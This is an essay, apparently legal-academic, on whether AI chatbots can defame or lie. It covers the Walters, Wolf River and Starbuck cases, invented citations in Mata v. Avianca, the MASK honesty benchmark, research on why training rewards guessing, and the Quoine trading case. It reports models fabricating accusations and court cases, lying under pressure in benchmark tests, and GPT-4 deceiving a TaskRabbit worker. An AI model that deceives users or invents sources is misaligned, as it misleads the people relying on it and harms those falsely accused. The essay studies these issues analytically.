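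If a human research assistant had told Riehl that they could not open a document and then described an accusation in it, it would have been easy to infer that the assistant was probably making the accusation up and knew it. ChatGPT's answers followed the same pattern, but in court this helped OpenAI, whose expert described the contradictions as red flags for the reader.

It is much less clear that the same inference works for a language model. ChatGPT's earlier reply was probably still in its input when it generated the summary, but that does not show that anything in the model represented the summary as unfounded. Researchers have begun to test whether models make statements that conflict with what they internally represent as true.

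Such evidence might not have helped Walters even if he had had it. Courts require a claimant who sues an organisation to show that the state of mind was "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Adams takes this to mean that individuals within the organisation must have acted with actual malice. The rule is narrower than respondeat superior, so it would not have been enough for an accountant at OpenAI to know that Walters was innocent. ChatGPT is not an individual within the organisation, so a court would have to change the rule to count the program's knowledge as the company's.

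### Grimmelmann's two questions

In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann asks whether ChatGPT can commit libel and finds two philosophical problems. The first is whether an AI can produce meaning, since libel requires a false statement of fact. The second is whether an AI can have knowledge, since libel of a public figure also requires knowledge or recklessness.

A sentence can have a meaning that nobody intended, as the misprinted slogan in the Georgia telephone directory did for its readers. Dan Burk's *Asemic Defamation* (2024) argues that AI output is not meaningful enough to be defamatory, which the online reading guide *AI and Defamation* calls the "most pungent" argument of its kind. Defamation law offers this argument little support, because judges usually decide what a statement means by how readers understand it. Artemus Jones won his case although the newspaper had not been trying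 to write about him. Cason also took the reader's point of view. Because of what Riehl knew about ChatGPT, she found that the summary did not state facts. A reader who knew less might have taken it as fact.

As for knowledge, Grimmelmann discusses Searle's Chinese Room and the Turing Test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. But he argues that lawyers do not have to accept philosophers' answers. The law has always treated artificial persons with what he calls a "healthy artificiality". Judges held that a corporation could defame someone without first settling whether it has a mind, and he sees no obvious reason to demand more of a computer.

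He is right that a court could declare that a program knows things, but the comparison with corporations is less helpful in deciding when it should. A company that commits libel with actual malice does so through people who knew or suspected the truth. A plaintiff must show that those people had that state of mind, which limits how artificial the company's knowledge can be. For a program, a court would need some other test. If it held that ChatGPT knows everything in its training data, any false output that contradicted a document in the data would count as a knowing lie, whatever precautions OpenAI had taken. Walters would still have lost under that test, because the lawsuit Riehl asked about was too recent to be in the data.

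### Telling the company

Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?*, focuses instead on what the company knows. He argues, tentatively, that an AI company may act with actual malice if it is notified that its software is producing a particular false statement and refuses to act. Until then, the company knows only that some of its outputs are false. The notice gives someone there a specific reason to doubt a particular accusation, so the company is making a decision if it lets the chatbot keep repeating it.

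On his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh compares OpenAI to a newspaper reporter who plans to write that a man pleaded guilty to a federal crime and calls the man, who denies it. Volokh says that publishing the story without looking into the denial would be "textbook" reckless disregard. He relies on *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), in which nobody at a newspaper listened to tapes it had access to that could have cleared the man it was accusing. The Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice based on "purposeful avoidance of the truth".

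The argument works well against a company that throws the letter away, but it is harder to apply to one that reads the letter and doesn't know whether to believe it. A corrupt mayor has good reason to tell OpenAI that a true bribery story is false. If a bare denial created liability, companies would find it cheapest to block whatever anybody complained about, true or not.

The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* therefore proposes stricter conditions. The complainant would have to supply the exact prompt and output, explain why the claim is false in enough detail for the company to verify it, and show concrete harm. The company would not be liable if the user had asked for the accusation or steered the chatbot towards it. Most of this is sensible, but requiring the exact prompt and output is awkward because a language model can repeat the same accusation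 in different words, in answer to a different question. The company could then say that nobody had warned it about that particular sentence.

A rule based on knowledge can also reward companies for not finding out. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that developers regularly "red-team" their models, deliberately provoking harmful outputs such as false accusations of serious misconduct. They ask whether the results create a real risk of liability, and so an incentive to invest in safety. Under Volokh's theory, that risk might instead discourage testing. A company whose testers discover that its chatbot accuses a certain mayor of bribery knows much the same as one that has received the mayor's letter, while a company that runs no tests has no such knowledge. The mayor could then rely on *Harte-Hanks* only by showing that the company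 was avoiding the truth on purpose and not merely saving money.

### Removing one false statement

A company usually can't delete a chatbot's accusation the way a newspaper can take down an article, because the language model computes each answer afresh and has no stored sentence to remove. The company can train the model further to make the accusation less likely, or try to block it before the user sees it by filtering the output or, if the chatbot searches the web, checking the answer against the pages it cites.

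These measures sometimes work. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, sent OpenAI a formal notice about false statements by ChatGPT. According to the Federalist Society's *When AI Defames*, he dropped the matter in February 2024 after OpenAI corrected the statements, and he also cited the cost of litigation.

In a German case, one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, confused some publishing companies with another firm that was suspected of illegal practices, the University of Technology Sydney reports (UTS, 2026). The companies sent Google a formal warning, but according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a later search, on 10 February 2026, returned much the same accusations. Google argued that search engines are liable for other people's content only if they ignore notice of an obvious violation. A Munich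 court held Google directly responsible because the overview organised material from several sources into an answer that none of them contained. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google plans to appeal.

Filters also have trouble with names. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, confused him with Jeffrey Battle, who had been convicted of a crime. A crude filter that stopped Bing from connecting the name with the crime would protect the technologist but also hide a true fact about the other man.

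Actual malice depends as much on why a correction failed as on the fact that it failed. A company that tries several filters and still misses some versions of the accusation has not refused to act, and on Cason's reasoning its efforts would count in its favour. But it can rarely say that it had no choice, because it could always have its chatbot decline to answer questions about the person until it had solved the problem. Users would then lose accurate answers as well, which matters little for most private individuals but much more for a senator.

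### What a disclaimer can do

OpenAI's warnings helped it in two ways in *Walters*. They were part of the reason a reasonable reader would not have taken the summary as fact, and Cason also treated them as evidence that the company was not reckless. Goldman observes that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing more of these cases.

Volokh does not think disclaimers are enough. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, he argues that a disclaimer cannot work as a contractual waiver. Users may agree to accept the risk of errors, but Walters was not the user and had agreed to nothing. Readers also do not ignore everything that comes with a warning. For example, anyone told that a babysitter "may" have a conviction for assault will probably look for another one.

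The reasoning about meaning depends heavily on the fact that Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. Inforrm, a media law blog, suggests that this reasoning will become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI systems and stop checking their output. Delaware law is also less favourable to the companies than the test Cason applied. According to Adams, a claimant there does not have to prove that any reader believed the statement.

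A warning is weakest as an answer to the notice theory. Users who read "ChatGPT can make mistakes" learn that any answer might be wrong, but not that OpenAI has received a letter, with court records attached, showing that this one is. A person who says "I'm sometimes wrong" before repeating a story they know to be false is still lying. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

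The best argument for treating companies more leniently may be one that Volokh describes in *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. A chatbot's tentative answer can give people a useful start on their research even if some of it is wrong. This argument fits Riehl, who checked the summary and discarded it, but not people who make decisions based on what they have just read.

### Careless design

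Volokh suggests that private claimants could also sue for negligent design, which does not require anyone at the company to have known about the statement. He uses the same product analogy as Ayres and Balkin. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's summary, the theory is most promising for private individuals who can show a loss, such as a lost job or income. The nurse from the first section would meet both conditions.

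She would need evidence of what a careful developer would have done, which Walters failed to produce. Her expert might start with the precautions for companies that two White & Case lawyers recommend in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). These include testing models before release for false claims about individuals, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, and having a person review answers on sensitive subjects such as crime. The lawyers consider disclaimers alone insufficient. They also say in passing that algorithms cannot form the intent that liability requires, and then discuss fault only in terms of the company's conduct.

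*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may test this route. Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The customers had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed. Executives tried to correct the error with Google's tools and failed, as Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports. The company sued Google in March 2025.

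Wolf River's complaint has nearly everything that was missing in *Walters*. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the company's chief executive had assured them that the claims were false. The company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Its lawyers also allege that none of the web pages Google cited contained the accusation. This suggests a precaution that a jury could understand, namely checking whether a source supports the sentence attached to it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case "considerably stronger" than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses.

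So far the litigation has been about which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the thirty-day deadline. No ruling on fault has been reported since. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private claimant, it could win ordinary compensation without proving that any person or AI system knew the statement was false.

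### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and the case settled within four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements allegedly generated by its AI tools, including claims that he had committed sexual assault, taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and shot a man in the leg. He has to prove actual malice in the Google case because both sides accept for now that he is a public figure.

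Starbuck relies partly on notice to Google. In December 2023 he complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent Google two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached its legal department. All 22 statements date from 14 August or later.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. The judge reasoned that the letters might have identified the same accusations and reached the people responsible for Google AI's outputs, and that those people might have failed to act when they could have. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers. Adams would not rule that the legal department had no responsibility for the outputs, because running such a system takes many people.

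This gives Volokh's theory limited support, because at this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the claimant's allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer discuss the ruling in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), whose summary calls the state's pleading rules "unusually permissive". Nobody has yet put the letters before the court. If they complained about the Capitol riot claim and did not mention a shooting, Starbuck will have to argue that a company which knows its chatbot invents crimes about a man should also doubt the next accusation. That seems reasonable after the third or fourth invention, but it goes further than Volokh's example of a reporter who ignores a denial of one particular fact.

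Starbuck's other argument bears most closely on what a program knows. He says that Google AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it told him 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google replied that he could not call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and also ask the court to believe these statements. Adams declined to rule out that the program can understand its own design, that it therefore "knows" Google built it to defame people like Starbuck, and that it had reported this accurately.

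Even on that theory, the program's knowledge would only be evidence of what people at Google had done, and Starbuck would still have to prove that those people acted with actual malice. Adams called the theory "sensational", a word that *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also highlights. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had earlier dismissed the chatbot's supposed admissions as "red herrings" that prove nothing about the facts or the law. That is the better view, because models' statements about themselves are so unreliable, unless somebody can show that this model has access to information about what people at Google did.

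Adams also thought Starbuck's case was strengthened by his allegation that Google AI makes up its sources, since courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. When a journalist invents an article to support an accusation, that is good evidence that the journalist knew there was no real one. But an article invented by a program is little evidence of anyone's state of mind at Google, unless someone there knew the program was inventing sources and let it continue.

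## Invented court citations and the words "hallucinate" and "lie"

In March 2023, two months before ChatGPT made up the embezzlement claim about Walters, two New York lawyers filed a document in federal court that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, looked for decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing.

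Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what happened next. Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and took to be "like a super search engine". Its first answer was general and cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions, at least six of which did not exist. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by a different man, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked it for style but read none of the cases.

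Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the decisions. In April Castel ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers filed the excerpts from ChatGPT. They did not admit where the excerpts came from until 25 May. In June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and made them write to Mata and to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

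### Three ways to say what ChatGPT did

Saying that ChatGPT *lied* to Schwartz portrays him as its victim, and courts are often lenient with people who believed a liar. Schwartz and LoDuca relied on a 2015 ruling in which a court declined to sanction a junior lawyer who had trusted a client's false signed statement. Schwartz's first affidavit encouraged the comparison. He wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content" and attached screenshots in which it answered that the cases were real.

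If ChatGPT *hallucinated* the cases, it looks more like a patient than a liar, and people do not blame a patient for a delusion. In that case, the error appears to be a breakdown in something that normally works, so Schwartz was unlucky and OpenAI has a defect to repair. The law firm took roughly this position in a public statement that Carrier Management (2023) quotes. It admitted only a "good faith mistake" in failing to believe that technology could be "making up cases out of whole cloth".

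The most accurate of the three descriptions is that ChatGPT *produced likely text that was false*. On this description, nothing in the system broke and nothing in it is to blame. The obvious questions are why a lawyer with thirty years' experience used a text generator as a database of cases, and what OpenAI had told its users about it. But the description is too coarse to distinguish a model that contains no information about *Varghese* from one that somehow represents *Varghese* as invented.

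Schwartz changed his account. By June he was saying that ChatGPT had answered "without regard for the truth", and that he had asked it about *Varghese* only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. His May affidavit had strongly suggested that he asked earlier and that the reply reassured him. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

### What the court found about the lawyers

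The standard for imposing sanctions depended on who raised the issue. Castel raised it himself, so he had to find "subjective bad faith". If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that objectively unreasonable conduct would have been enough.

Castel found bad faith in both lawyers, for different reasons. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, had read Avianca's brief, and understood that the judge could not find the cases either. Castel concluded that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that two of the cases did not exist and "consciously avoided confirming that fact", which courts can treat as knowledge. "Poor and sloppy research" alone would not have been enough. Schwartz had also called ChatGPT a supplement to his research when it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

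LoDuca had sworn to the truth of an affidavit he had no part in writing, without asking any questions about it. To get more time, he had also told the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Castel did not impute Schwartz's knowledge to him, because a judge must assess each lawyer separately in sanctions cases. The firm was jointly liable without a finding about its state of mind, since the rule holds firms responsible for their lawyers except in exceptional circumstances.

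Castel wrote that LoDuca "lied to the Court", but he did not say that ChatGPT lied. He wrote that it "fabricated" cases and, when Schwartz told it to provide some, "complied by making them up". Those are human verbs too, but the ruling did not depend on them. His findings concern what the two lawyers read, searched for and swore to, and would stand if he had written that ChatGPT "lied" or "hallucinated". He distinguished the 2015 case because the junior lawyer there had been given no reason to suspect a falsehood. Mata's lawyers did not have that excuse once Avianca said the cases could not be found, even if ChatGPT had lied in the fullest sense.

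### What the verbs require

To lie is to state something one believes to be false, intending someone else to accept it as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard definition to separate lies from other false outputs. A person who invents a court case almost always knows it is fake, because they remember inventing it. But ChatGPT may have generated *Varghese* without internally representing it as false. Nobody examined the model to find out, and Castel did not need to know in order to rule.

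Hallucinating requires less knowledge than lying but more perception. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article by philosophers in Scientific American, illustrates this with Macbeth's dagger. Macbeth is using his eyes as he normally does, and although they are usually reliable, this time they fail him. ChatGPT was not looking at real cases and misreading them when it invented citations. The metaphor fits a little better when a model has the relevant material in its input and still gets it wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time. Even they say that a model's hallucination differs fundamentally from the human experience.

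The word "hallucinate" also covers several kinds of failure that different people could have prevented. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) lists missing source material, unclear prompts, manipulation of the training data, and plausible text that nobody verified. An unclear prompt is usually the user's doing. An outsider may have manipulated the data, though a developer might have caught it. A court that accepts "the model hallucinated" as an explanation still doesn't know which of these happened.

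A Scientific American article proposes "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring whether what one says is true. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. The article argues that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its answers are correct, because it cannot care whether they are true.

One objection to calling ChatGPT a bullshitter is that not caring is itself a state of mind. A stone does not care about the truth either, and nobody calls it a bullshitter. Defenders of the term can reply that they mean only a lack of concern for truth, and that ChatGPT differs from a stone because people ask it questions and it produces what look like answers. That reply works, but the word then no longer implies blame, because a human bullshitter deserves criticism for ignoring something they could have attended to.

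Calling an AI system's output bullshit does not accuse the system of recklessness, even metaphorically, although indifference to the truth sounds like recklessness. In law, recklessness requires conscious disregard, and a system that merely lacks any concern for truth has disregarded nothing. The best example of Frankfurt's bullshitter in *Mata* is LoDuca, who checked the filing for "flow" and then declared under penalty of perjury that it was true.

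Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining bullshit in terms of how a system works. On their definition, a system bullshits if it answers factual questions without any step that assesses whether the answers are true. The same language model could therefore stop bullshitting once its developer made it check citations against a database. This definition helps a claimant because it identifies a missing precaution. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures indifference to truth, and reports that fine-tuning on human feedback, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly, significantly increased it. But the paper also counts paltering (misleading people with true statements) as indifference, which is an odd label because people who palter have usually chosen those statements carefully.

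### Whether the words protect companies

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, argue that human-like language draws attention away from developers and helps them distance themselves from the harm their products cause. They write for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group that wants legislators to treat chatbots as products. Instead of saying that a chatbot changed its mind, they would say that it "produced inconsistent outputs". (They still call false outputs "hallucinations", which shows how hard the word is to avoid.)

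Brookings makes a similar argument about statutes. It argues that the phrase "AI makes a decision" combines two events: a program generating an output and somebody choosing to act on it. In *Mata*, ChatGPT generated the citations, Schwartz chose to use them, and LoDuca chose to sign. Brookings would reserve "decide" for people and institutions and use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a statute would name the contractor that deploys the face-matching software, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match.

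The argument that these words shift blame is stronger than the evidence for it. Brookings describes research showing that people respond to computers socially and that human-like design increases trust. This may help explain why Schwartz believed ChatGPT, but it does not measure whom people hold responsible afterwards. The words could also hurt a company, since "OpenAI's chatbot lied about me" is a more damaging complaint than "OpenAI's chatbot made an error". Technical verbs do not necessarily make a sentence mention the company either, as "The system generated an inaccurate output" leaves out everyone who built, sold or used the system. The more useful part of the Brookings proposal is the demand that a law name those people.

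Both pieces also assert that these systems have no intent or understanding. Their argument about accountability, like Ayres and Balkin's, does not depend on this claim, and part of the claim can be tested. Researchers can at least check whether a model has a stable answer to a question and whether it will say something else when it has a reason to.

### A test for contradicting a belief

Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, built the MASK benchmark to do this. Most earlier tests of "honesty" checked whether a model's answers were true, so a model could look more honest just because it had more factual knowledge. MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers without that pressure.

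Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers first give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which telling the truth conflicts with another aim, such as writing a persuasive press statement. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to see whether the model relies on the same fact elsewhere. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, the researchers treat the model as having no belief about the fact, so nothing it says about that fact counts as a lie. Another language model extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares the positions. Human labels for a sample of 150 matched the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time.

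If a statement counts as a lie only when it contradicts what the model believes, invented citations like *Varghese* would mostly not be lies, because a model that gives a different answer each time it is asked about a case has no belief about it.

Of the ten models whose lying rates the researchers list, Grok 2 had the highest rate, at 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 26.6%. GPT-4o's rate was 44.5%. None was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate but tended to be less honest. Telling a model to be truthful helped only somewhat, raising the honesty of two small Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points.

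Those models are now old, and newer results vary widely. On a stricter version of the score, which counts only cases where the model has an identifiable belief, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts Meta's Code World Model at around 45% honest and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 88.3%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another study using the MASK method, which found that about 83% yielded to pressure and that greater capability did not guarantee honesty. So "AI models lie" is too general even on this definition, because the answer depends on the model.

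It may also depend on the task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often each won as the secret impostor in a game of deception, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result is a reason not to treat a MASK score as a measure of character, like a witness's testimony that someone is honest.

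### What MASK leaves out

The benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its belief but assumes the other part of the definition of lying, the intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues say that this intent is built into the examples and that they do not check for it separately. According to Scale Labs, between 15% and 25% of the prompts in most categories ask directly for the falsehood, and about half do in the disinformation category. A model that writes a false press release on request has contradicted its belief, but the person who asked for it knows it is false. If anybody intends to deceive the public, it is most obviously that person, and the model's role is closer to a ghostwriter's.

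Other prompts only make the truth inconvenient, and the user may be the one deceived. False answers to these prompts are better candidates for lies, but a model that has learned to give people what they seem to want could produce them without trying to influence what anyone believes.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter condition for using such words. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Much of Nim's other signing looked like repeated begging for food.

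Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers are at risk of the same mistake. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 posed as a person with impaired vision to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to help it with a test designed to keep out bots. They point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Ren and colleagues cite the same episode as an example of deception, but add that anecdotes cannot show how common such behaviour is.

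Summerfield and colleagues define deception as misleading another agent with false information "whilst privately maintaining an accurate representation" of the facts. They advise caution with the word when researchers cannot show that a model did both. They accept that mental vocabulary is hard to avoid and sometimes reasonable, but they worry that a model can take on many roles, and playing a role convincingly does not reveal a wish to do what the character would do.

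MASK partly meets this condition. It provides numbers instead of anecdotes, and its neutral questions serve as a control. But it finds the accurate representation by asking the model in a separate conversation. A model that answers correctly there may not use the correct answer at all when it writes as a press officer. To show that the model represents the correct answer while it states a false one, researchers have to examine its internals.

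*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes changing the numbers that a Llama model computes internally as it writes, pushing them in a direction associated with honest answers. The model's MASK honesty score rose from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Something inside the model therefore affects whether it stays with its neutral answer, which counts against Scientific American's suggestion that the output may have no connection to any internal representation. But the experiment does not show that the model represented each falsehood as false when it produced it.

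Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers, using a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. In 83.6% of the clear cases, its replies matched their verdict on whether it had lied. The model may have been answering the factual question again without the pressure, rather than confessing. That would support the finding that it has a stable belief but add little about what it was aiming at.

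### Why training rewards guessing

Most false outputs that reach court are more like *Varghese* than like a lie in MASK. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain how ordinary training produces them in two stages.

Imagine taking a model that has finished only the first stage, predicting text, and using it to sort statements into true and false, by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Half the statements in the test are true, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between the mistakes the model makes as a sorter and the errors it makes as a writer:

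error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is usually small after this stage. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is also tiny. If the model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, at least nearly 20% of the birthday statements it writes will be false.

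Birthdays are difficult for a model because they follow no pattern. It can learn to spell from general regularities, but it has to see a birthday to learn it. Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Similarly, a model can easily learn the format of legal citations, but the format doesn't show which case starts on page 1339 of a particular volume.

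The second stage of training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but it often does the opposite. Developers tune models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They compare such guessing to students bluffing in an exam, and recommend changing how the main tests score uncertainty.

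Williams and Tobin-Miyaji call hallucinations inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues' account gives developers less of an excuse. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be useless, so how often a model guesses depends partly on what developers choose to reward. Walters lost partly because he could not say what a careful developer would have done differently, so this point is more useful to a claimant like him than proof that the chatbot lied. A developer could answer that every competitor trains for the same tests, and that a model that often declined to answer would fall behind in the rankings. A court might accept that as evidence of normal practice, but it would still have to ask whether the practice was reasonable.

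### Accurate descriptions and legal fault

"Guessed" fairly describes how the model produced the three birthdays, because its answer changed each time and the account of its training explains why it gave one at all. The word is probably fair for *Varghese* too. "Lied" is defensible when a model gives a steady answer to neutral questions, contradicts it when the truth is inconvenient, and was not told to write a falsehood. Even then "lied" is shorthand, and "contradicted its own neutral answer" is safer until somebody shows what the model represented at the time. "Hallucinated" is too well established to disappear, but courts should not use it to explain why an output was false.

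Saying that a model "lied" or "hallucinated" does not establish legal fault, even where the description is accurate. Lying is not generally a legal wrong for humans either. A claimant suing for fraud must also prove, among other things, that they relied on the lie and lost something by it, and a defendant can be liable for negligence without having lied. More importantly, the mental element concerns the person or company on trial, and these words describe only the program. If a developer saw test results showing that its model contradicted its own belief and released the model anyway, those results could be used against the developer as evidence of what it knew.

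Castel considered a criminal statute that punishes anyone who forges a federal judge's signature or offers a document in evidence knowing that the signature on it is false. He found no violation because the fake opinions carried no signatures. If ChatGPT had added them, a prosecutor would have had to prove that Schwartz and LoDuca knew they were false, perhaps by pointing to Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese*. Proof that ChatGPT had lied to them about the signatures would have helped the defence by suggesting that they didn't know.

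## Trading programs and the state of mind of the people behind them

Schwartz relied on a program whose workings he did not understand. Trading firms have traditionally known how their software decides what to buy and sell, because somebody wrote the rules. Two appeals courts have used those rules to work out what the people behind a trading program knew or intended, without having to discuss whether the program had a mind.

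### Ether at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a company could keep the proceeds of very profitable trades that its software had made overnight. Quoine ran an exchange where people swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It also ran a market-making program, which copied prices from other exchanges and kept offers to buy and sell open so that users always had someone to trade with. Quoine did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. B2C2, an English company, did a little of the rest, using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely by himself.

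B2C2's software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped when there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether B2C2 sold. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April so few of the program's existing orders remained that Quoine's platform, which used them to value its customers' positions, calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The platform automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. The customers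 did not have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as irreversible. A risk statement elsewhere on its website warned that Quoine might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this was not part of the contract because users had not had enough notice of it. Quoine's main defence was that the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side behaved unconscionably and merely ought to have known of the mistake. Either way, Quoine had to prove what B2C2 knew or ought to have known, and nobody at B2C2 had known that the trades were taking place.

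### Whose knowledge, and when

Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They did so because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what he had programmed it to do. Two academic critics of the trial judgment had pointed out that if B2C2 were held to know nothing, anyone who traded by computer would be immune from the rules on mistake, however obvious the other side's error.

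The trial judge had compared the software with a kitchen blender. Someone who switches on a blender knows at that moment what it is doing, but someone who switches on a trading program may know very little about it. The judge therefore thought that the relevant knowledge was what the programmer knew when writing the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, a programmer's knowledge would not count if he discovered a fault on the exchange a week after writing the program and left it running to profit from the fault.

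For the majority, it would have been enough if Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and had set out to take advantage of that. He did not need to have foreseen the forgotten passwords and forced purchases. The evidence was against this. He had wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if an unlikely trade went through. He had twice lowered the fallback, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He knew that the exchange might run out of orders, but he had not seriously expected anyone to pay his price, and he had never thought about customers who traded with borrowed ether. The trial judge had called the choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

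Early the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine argued that the email showed he knew there had been a mistake. The majority replied that he wrote it after the trades, and that someone who had designed his software to exploit a breakdown would not have reacted that way.

The judges also held that the customers had not been mistaken about a *term* of the contract. This distinction comes from an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats thinking they were old. Such a buyer must keep the oats even if the seller knows he thinks they are old, unless the seller also knows he believes the contract requires old oats. Quoine's customers had assumed that the platform would work properly, but nobody had promised them this as part of the trade. The judges left open whether equity could help with such a mistake, so they still had to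 decide what Boonen knew.

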